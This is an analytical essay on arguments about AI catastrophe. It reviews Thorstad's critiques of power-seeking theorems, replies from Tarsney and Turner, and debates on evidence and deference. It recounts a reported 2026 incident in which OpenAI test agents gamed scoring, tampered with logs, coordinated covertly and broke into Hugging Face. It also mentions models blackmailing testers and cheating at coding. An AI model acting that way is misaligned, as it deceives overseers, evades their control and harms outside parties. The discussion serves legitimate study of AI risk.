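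He also complains that the model leaves out the designers, who have to set the weight on H. He thinks they would naturally make it large and could easily do so. The table partly supports him, because a large weight makes resources flow into H. But a larger weight also makes the agent remake H more thoroughly to fit its own idea of a good region. Designers would have to give it the right idea of what is good for people, which is much harder than telling it that people matter. Benson-Tilsen and Soares make this point when they say that human preferences are complicated and independent of the agent's. Thorstad correctly replies that their theorems do not support that claim, but the claim supports MIRI's argument more than the theorems do.

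Thorstad also doubts that the threat would remain after simple repairs. For example, an AI could estimate the probability γ that humans would judge an act not to be morally catastrophic, and multiply the act's utility by γ². An act worth 1,000 with γ = 0.01 would count for only 0.1, so the agent would prefer a harmless act worth 1. But an act worth a million with the same γ would count for 100, and the agent would prefer it to the harmless one. Thorstad also suggests ignoring every act with γ below some threshold, which avoids this problem. Both repairs assume that developers can get an AI to estimate γ honestly and act on the estimate, and the 2025 book denies that they know how to do anything like this.

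Thorstad's last objection is that the modelled agents have no moral understanding or motivation, whereas existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments. However, moral understanding is easier to achieve than moral motivation, and an AI could know exactly why people object to something and do it anyway. Thorstad accepts that someone might argue for this outcome, but he says they must argue for it rather than build it into the model.

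### Turner's theorem

Turner and colleagues instead count the reward functions for which each choice is optimal. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one permanent state, or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever it likes best. If four different rewards are shuffled among these four states, an agent that cares enough about the distant future does best by shutting down in only a quarter of the shuffles. In general, if one choice gives the agent a copy of every future that another choice offers, and perhaps more, it is optimal in at least as many shuffles. Turner and colleagues infer that such agents tend to avoid shutdown, and they conjecture that the agents would also accumulate resources at others' expense. Thorstad respects the mathematics but points out that the argument for catastrophe needs the conjecture, which Turner and colleagues did not prove.

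He also asks what would happen if designers replaced the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can never leave, where it does harmless things such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has twelve states and the room has three, Dreamland contains the best state in 80% of the shuffles. If such counts predict behaviour, developers can make an AI safe by offering it Dreamland. One could object that a clever AI would recognise Dreamland as shutdown under another name, but then the number of states is a poor guide to what the AI will do, and the original argument about shutdown fails too.

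### Misalignment without theorems

The 2026 paper raises three objections to Turner's theorem. The first two are the unproved step to catastrophe and the Dreamland problem. The third is that shuffled values don't motivate anyone to act. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but it doesn't follow that he could easily have become one. If he adds blackmail and murder to the list, more shuffles favour crime, but he is no more likely to commit one. The MIRI model now appears only in a footnote, which offers readers a longer version on request.

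The paper also discusses an informal argument, closer to the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that developers will deploy misaligned AI systems and that such systems would pursue some things far enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad replies that misalignment comes in degrees. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but a catastrophe would require an AI that cared far too little about whether people were disempowered, or cared so much about something else that it would accept their disempowerment to get it.

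Thorstad does not think the known failures of training show that misalignment would become so severe. In one experiment, an agent that had learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests. He thinks a system with broad training is much less likely to make this sort of mistake. His evidence includes a conversation with GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model. The computer scientist Stuart Russell had imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test drugs on them. Thorstad gave GPT-4o the same goal and asked whether it would consider doing this. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

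This is some evidence against the old worry that an AI would take instructions too literally because it did not know what people meant, but much weaker evidence about what an AI would do if it had strange goals and a real chance to achieve them. Thorstad says in the same paper that an AI hoping to disempower humanity would have no reason to reveal its plans. Yudkowsky and Soares can agree that a superintelligence would give excellent answers to moral questions.

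### The replies

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends part of what Thorstad doubts. He measures an agent's power by the range of outcomes, and probabilities of outcomes, it can bring about. Suppose we know only that an agent wants something and chooses whatever has the highest expected utility. If one position offers everything that another offers and more, the agent is more likely to choose the first, since extra options never make the best option worse. If the first position's range is wider in every direction, the agent will almost certainly choose that position and may take some risk to get it.

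Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so Tarsney's ranking often doesn't rank the options. Which one an agent prefers then depends on its goals. For example, suppose there are three possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, leaving the other two equally likely. In another, it can raise the probability of any one to 60%, leaving 20% for each of the others. An agent that values two outcomes at 1 and the third at 0 prefers the first position, where its expected value is 1 rather than 0.8. An agent that values one outcome at 1 and the others at 0 prefers the second, where its expected value is 0.6 rather than 0.5.

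The important exception is near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Tarsney thinks this would tempt most such agents unless they already had good prospects or would lose a lot by trying. His result therefore supports Yudkowsky and Soares, who expect a superintelligence to have a chance at such power, more than it supports anyone who expects many rival AI systems. But he does not argue that real AI systems would have anything like random goals, or that an AI must take power away from people to gain it, so the step to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit still depends on the AI's goals.

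In December 2024, Jonas Hallgren commented on one of Thorstad's blog updates that rejecting the idea of power-seeking because of MIRI's paper would go too far. He agreed that the early papers had flaws, but thought real systems provided plenty of evidence of power-seeking, and he pointed to later work. Thorstad conceded that it would be unfair to conclude much from the failure of MIRI's argument. He had included it partly because it had persuaded some effective altruists, and he thought Turner's work was far better. He had left out evolutionary arguments for power-seeking because they were separate and had not yet appeared in top journals or conferences. His papers therefore leave open whether a good argument for power-seeking exists.

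Soares still defends instrumental convergence in the 2025 book, but Turner has changed many of his views. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extended the theorem beyond agents that choose optimally, and conceded that trained agents need not come close to maximising reward. A later version of the 2021 paper, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results*, warns that reward functions do not always describe a trained agent's goals. In *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, Turner (2024) goes further, citing both papers and calling himself "kind of an expert on irrelevant counting arguments". He now sees reward as a tool for adjusting a network during training, and says he lost thousands of hours by mistaking it for the AI's goal. He still worries about people turning AI systems into agents and giving them large projects.

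Some people who think catastrophe likely object that Carlsmith's argument makes the risk look too small by multiplying the probabilities of many stages. Six premises at 80% each give a total of about 26%, while six at 90% give 53%, so slightly underestimating every premise can halve the total. Multiplying is legitimate if each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true, as Carlsmith's do, but the product still leaves out any route to catastrophe that skips a stage. The objection is a fair criticism of Carlsmith's original estimate of about 5%, but it does not answer Thorstad, who does not multiply probabilities and asks for better support for one step.

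### Agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating, according to beSpacific's (2026) repost of the opening of their report. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that the agents found a way to cheat on any task in the test within four hours. They then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated used an unsanctioned message board, and METR found that about 700 of them joined the attack.

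Nobody had told the agents to attack Hugging Face. They sought access and information because these were useful for something else, as Goal Pursuit predicts. OpenAI first reported that the agents were trying to steal solutions to the test, but METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how it was scored. The Decoder reports that METR had documented dozens of similar incidents across the major AI companies. The Hugging Face attack also makes GPT-4o's good answers less reassuring. At least one agent recognised the attack as malicious and refused to take part, but hundreds of others went ahead.

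The agents' behaviour is much weaker evidence for Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. The test asked them to hack things, so their readiness to hack is less surprising than it would be in, say, an AI that does accounts. The agents came from one company and had similar training, so they are not 1,200 independent cases. They also seem to have wanted a good score, which does not require disempowering humanity. More capable agents with the same aim might stop once they had the score, or they might go on to secure it against anyone who could take it away, as Yudkowsky and Soares would expect. These agents were too weak for their behaviour to show which is more likely.

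## Unsupported premises, appeals to authority and the response of effective altruists

Thorstad objects to the arguments that AI will rapidly improve itself and that it will seek power because he thinks each depends on a premise that nobody has supported well enough. The dispute is therefore partly about what counts as good support for a claim about machines that do not exist yet, and who is qualified to judge.

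### Deference to Yudkowsky

In the first *Epistemics* post, from April 2023, Thorstad writes that anyone can post on the EA Forum, but that members are much more likely to read and believe the opinions of the movement's celebrities. Some of his worries apply whoever the celebrities are, namely that members may stop challenging weak claims, settle on an opinion too early, or cite a celebrity's view as if it were evidence.

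Thorstad then names Yudkowsky as someone who may not deserve this trust, accusing him of "bombastic and inaccurate predictions" and of contradicting scholarly consensus because of elementary confusions. He complains that effective altruists still take Yudkowsky seriously when he urges people to concentrate on dying with dignity. That phrase goes back to a post of 1 April 2022, ostensibly an April Fool's joke. Kraus (2025) recounts in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* that Yudkowsky announced "death with dignity" as MIRI's new strategy, on the grounds that humanity was obviously not going to solve the alignment problem.

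The complaint is mostly about Yudkowsky's readers and the people who give him a platform. Thorstad asks whether they should amplify leading figures even when they suspect that those figures are wrong. He describes no particular prediction or confusion in the passage, and he calls the post's examples sketches rather than full defences. By Thorstad's own standard, a reader who doesn't know Yudkowsky's record has little reason to accept the charge against him. If the charge is true, Yudkowsky's conviction is weak evidence that superintelligence would kill everyone, but the strength of the argument in his book is unaffected.

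In 2024 Thorstad added a post on the role of legitimate authority in the effective altruism movement. His 2023 post, which compares scholarly publishing with the blog posts, podcasts and foundation reports that effective altruists rely on, already suggests what he thinks earns trust. At a journal, independent experts review a paper anonymously and can reject it or demand changes. When effective altruists commission reviews, he writes, the reviewers often lack the highest degree in their field, have published little and share the movement's outlook, and they can't stop publication. Many of the movement's best-known texts have young authors with similarly limited qualifications and publications. He doesn't object to deference itself, but suggests that more of it should go to traditional scholarship when both kinds of source cover the same topic.

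### Choosing targets by where they were published

Thorstad uses a similar test when deciding what to criticise. In December 2024 he told a reader that his choice depends largely on whether an argument's proponents can publish it in top journals and conferences. Academics tend to be sceptical of arguments that have not been published this way, and answering them does little for an academic career. The singularity hypothesis qualified because Bostrom and Chalmers had defended it, and power-seeking because of work at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He would also like Oxford philosophers to write fewer forum posts and more papers. When an idea first appears online, he says, philosophers tend to doubt that anyone has really done the research.

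In *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review*, the philosopher Neil Levy discusses evidence that papers journals had already accepted did not do particularly well when resubmitted with cosmetic changes. He concludes that what gets published is somewhat arbitrary, but that journals may still do a reasonable job of selecting excellent papers. If he is right, publication is fair evidence that a paper is good, but the lack of it is much weaker evidence that an argument is bad, especially if its authors never sent it to a journal. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the main statement of their case as a book for the general public.

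Thorstad gives a reason to be wary of prestige. In the first *Epistemics* post, he complains that effective altruists buy respectability with research institutes at Oxford and Cambridge and with symposia at major machine-learning conferences. One symposium offered $100,000 in prizes for papers. If money can bring an argument to a prestigious venue, the venue is weaker evidence that the argument is good. A refereed paper does seem much harder to buy than a symposium, as Thorstad could reply. But he also thinks that funding pulls scholars toward existential risk and toward opinions that funders like, and refereeing only partly corrects for that.

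Thorstad submitted his paper on power-seeking theorems to the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science*, but an editor rejected it. In an explanation that Thorstad quotes in a forum comment, the editor described the arguments the paper criticised as "all over the place", from napkin maths to speculative metaphysics, and thought only a small minority of the material could count as philosophy of computer science. The editor also thought that the people making these arguments wanted to pretend they were doing science, and worried that "publishing a critical takedown of these arguments could lend legitimacy to that appearance".

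Thorstad says leading journals most often reject his papers on effective altruism because referees or editors consider the positions they discuss too poor to deserve comment. He is unlikely to write a paper about an argument like MIRI's until a good journal or conference has published it, and an editor may reject a paper against it because they think the argument is too bad to discuss. The academic literature could then contain neither a defence nor a refutation, and someone who searched it could not tell whether philosophers had found a flaw or had never looked for one.

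The editor may well be right about the arguments, but a private rejection gives effective altruists, whom Thorstad hopes to influence, no reasons they can check.

Thorstad's test doesn't shield MIRI completely, because published authors rely on instrumental convergence too. His papers have much less to do with the book's more distinctive claims, such as that humanity gets only one try, and his blog is the natural place to discuss those. In December 2024, before the book appeared, he was reluctant to blog more about AI because his papers already covered most of what he felt comfortable speculating about. He was thinking instead about the history of failed warnings, including past overestimates of the danger from self-replicating nanobots. He also mentioned Petra Kosonen's argument that, since past predictions of catastrophe have failed, current ones probably will too.

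### Why he gives no probabilities

Effective altruists usually state how likely they think a hypothesis is, but Thorstad does not do this in his academic papers. He explains that his arguments don't justify a specific probability and that referees would make him remove one. When he calls the arguments for a claim inconclusive, he means to let readers decide how weak the arguments are and what probability follows. He adds that most of his academic readers are already much less confident than he is in many of the claims he criticises. One referee asked him to strengthen the wording of a paper on the value of reducing existential risk. When he writes for effective altruists, he tries to say as precisely as he can how plausible he finds different hypotheses.

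In an older comment about models of future risk, Thorstad wrote that assignments of probability "are not arguments, but rather statements in need of argument". By that standard, Yudkowsky's near-certainty and Carlsmith's 10% both need a defence, as would a very low estimate from Thorstad.

But a donor has to decide before anyone has supplied the defence. A programme that removed one thousandth of whatever extinction risk AI poses would save, in expectation, 800,000 of the world's roughly 8 billion people if that risk is 10%, but only 800 if it is one in 10,000. Finding the arguments for catastrophe inconclusive is compatible with either level of risk, yet the donor might fund the programme in the first case and malaria nets in the second.

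In his December 2024 exchange with Thorstad, Jonas Hallgren agreed that people had not been clear enough about how AI would lead to an existential catastrophe. But he wondered whether spending money on "relatively shaky foundations" might still make sense, because AI powerful enough to transform society will arrive only once. Thorstad's standard doesn't rule this out, but it does require some argument that the risk is large enough to matter.

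### How effective altruists responded

Several readers replied warmly to Thorstad's blog update of December 2024. On 16 December, a philosopher posting as mhendric wrote that the blog had the highest-quality criticism of effective altruism they had found and had changed their mind on a handful of issues. They told non-philosophers that *Ethics*, which published Thorstad's *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, is roughly philosophy's equivalent of *Science* or *Nature*.

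The same commenter was disheartened that major organisations, including the career adviser 80,000 Hours and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, had done so little with the papers. The commenter felt that the work "was briefly acknowledged, then simply ignored". They had expected people who favour long-term causes to repair their numerical models or build new ones, for example to allow for background risk, the chance that some other catastrophe destroys humanity even if a project succeeds in preventing one. The commenter had seen no new models of this kind and asked readers to send any they knew of.

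David Mathers, another forum user, also found it disturbing how far leading organisations seemed to have ignored what he called "very serious work". But he thought Thorstad tends to push points in his own favour "a bit far", and he was much less confident than Thorstad that it is extreme to assume a very low yearly risk in the future.

Both complaints are mainly about Thorstad's papers on how much good it does to reduce existential risk, so they are poor evidence that organisations ignored his papers on AI. They also come from people who liked his work enough to read it and comment. Thorstad has made a similar complaint about Open Philanthropy. He says it used to commission academic reviews of some of its better-known reports, but not all of the reviews were enthusiastic, and action did not always follow.

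The EA Forum was more welcoming. Toby Tremlett, who was planning its debate weeks for 2025, asked Thorstad which beliefs the community examines too little. Thorstad suggested two topics other than AI: biological risks and the "time of perils", the hypothesis that existential risk is high now but will later fall to a low level.

Hallgren wrote on 18 December that it annoyed him that Thorstad sometimes did not engage with the core claims of longtermism and existential risk, and that deeper assumptions seemed to go unexamined. He had the impression that some of Thorstad's arguments relied on discounting future welfare or on person-affecting views, which give little or no weight to creating additional happy people. Thorstad answered that he relies on neither, because he thinks both are false. Two years earlier, when Thorstad (2022) launched the blog in *New blog*, Noah Scales had instead objected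 that it seemed to reinforce the effective altruism community's prevailing views about climate risk. Readers of the 2024 update also argued over whether Thorstad's post about the blogger Scott Alexander and race science undermined his credibility on other subjects. Mathers replied that people could judge the philosophical arguments for themselves.

### "Unfalsifiable stories of doom"

Other critics accuse Yudkowsky and Soares more bluntly of leaving their claims unsupported. Collier writes in her review that their book has "premises that aren't fully explained". In November 2025 the founders of Mechanize, a company that wants to automate all valuable work in the economy, published a longer attack, *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue that Yudkowsky and Soares rely on parables instead of evidence. They say the chapter on why training would produce misaligned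 AI contains a dialogue of about 800 words between two aliens and over 1,400 words about an imaginary AI company, but "effectively zero empirical research".

Barnett and his co-authors ask for a theory that makes testable predictions about today's systems; they don't demand to see an existing murderous superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares say that friendly behaviour is weak evidence about an AI's goals, because companies trained the AI to act friendly. Barnett and his co-authors answer that one could be equally suspicious of a colleague who brings in homemade cookies, since many motives, including poisoning everyone, would lead to the same act. They think this suspicion is implausible without specific evidence of a plot.

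The comparison is only partly fair, because people learn a lot about each other's motives over a lifetime together and nobody has this kind of experience with AI. But if friendly behaviour is treated as weak evidence and hostile behaviour as confirmation, it is hard to see what could count against the theory.

The book's online supplement offers evidence of strange drives, including AI models that blackmailed people in tests, cheated at coding or encouraged users' delusions. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is recognisably human behaviour, so it fits a theory of human-like drives better than one of alien drives. Nick Laing, an EA Forum commenter, found some of it at least somewhat alien and called the evidence weak but meaningful. The distinction matters less than both sides suggest, since a human-like AI that blackmails people could also be dangerous.

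They also dispute the comparison with evolution. Natural selection can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and nothing that an organism learns during its life. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains AI, adjusts every number in the network directly. They think it is more like upbringing, and someone raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will very probably condemn it too. A commenter called nonn objected that developers have much less control than this implies, because they can adjust those numbers only through a fairly simple scoring rule and update procedure. Nonn added that the rule and procedure would easily fit into DNA, and that developers often choose the scoring rule by trial and error. The objection is reasonable, because being able to change every number doesn't help developers who don't know which changes would produce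 good values. But nonn overlooks the training data, which carry far more detail about human behaviour than a simple scoring rule does.

The most general defence of MIRI's way of arguing came in comments on the essay on the EA Forum. One commenter wrote that many arguments about AI risk have to be logical rather than empirical, because there are good reasons to think dangerous behaviour will not appear, or will be easy to counter, until systems are very capable. If a person can think of a way for an AI to deceive its trainers that current models could not carry out, a more capable future model might think of it too, and the commenter considered that reason enough for concern. The commenter added that when researchers do produce such behaviour in the laboratory, critics dismiss the experiment as artificial, although its purpose was only to show that the behaviour is possible. Another commenter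 pointed out that Yudkowsky had long ago objected to critics who accept only one kind of evidence.

This is a good answer to anyone who rejects every argument about future systems for lack of data, but a weaker one to Thorstad, who does not insist on experiments. A logical argument supports its conclusion only as far as its premises are supported, and the example of the deceptive AI shows only that such an AI is possible. Yudkowsky and Soares need to show that such an AI is close to inevitable. For that they need to know what values training tends to produce, which they cannot work out by logic alone.

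A commenter named Tristan objected that critics should answer the best version of an argument. He thought the claim about alien preferences was irrelevant, because even a superintelligent human with selfish goals could bring disaster. He argued instead that an AI that optimises for anything short of what humanity collectively wants would be disastrous, and that nobody can define what that is. He traced this version to Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, among other places. He and his friends had found flaws in the book and ways to repair them, and he wanted critics to do the same.

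Yarrow Bouchard, who had encouraged cross-posting the essay, replied that an argument without alien preferences is no longer Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, and that they would probably reject it. Yudkowsky and Soares had presented the book as the current statement of their case, so a critic could reasonably treat it as their position. Bouchard mentioned that Thorstad was writing a series in response to the book and saw no problem with him discussing only the book. But Bouchard agreed that refuting Yudkowsky and Soares would not refute everyone who worries about AI.

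Both have a point. A critic needs only the book to argue that it fails to prove its thesis, but must also address Tristan's version to argue that AI is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Barnett and colleagues start by arguing that the book fails to prove its thesis, and sometimes write as if they had also shown that a catastrophe is unlikely.

Another commenter disputed that MIRI deserves credit for predicting how modern AI would misbehave. Researchers who train AI by reward had seen systems exploit their scoring rules long before. In a 1998 paper, a simulated cyclist that was supposed to ride to a target learned to collect more reward by circling it. This makes MIRI's prediction less original, but it also shows that one of the failures MIRI warns about is real and keeps recurring, which gives some support to the premise that developers do not always get what they train for.

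Much of the thread was about money. Laing distrusted the essay because its authors run a company that would profit from faster AI. The reply was that MIRI pays Yudkowsky $600,000 a year and Soares $235,000 to warn about AI. Barnett thought the claim that money had shaped Yudkowsky's views was very weak, and said he had formed his own views before founding Mechanize.

Yudkowsky joined this part of the discussion, writing that he had received a one-time gift of cryptocurrency, separate from MIRI, partly so that he would feel free to change his mind. He said he had already changed MIRI's mission twice. In 2001, when the organisation had been pushing ahead with building AI, he realised that alignment might need work. In the early 2020s he concluded that technical research would not finish in time. This is a reasonable answer to the suspicion that he says what donors want to hear. However, both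 changes made him more worried about AI, so readers cannot tell from them what evidence would make him less worried.
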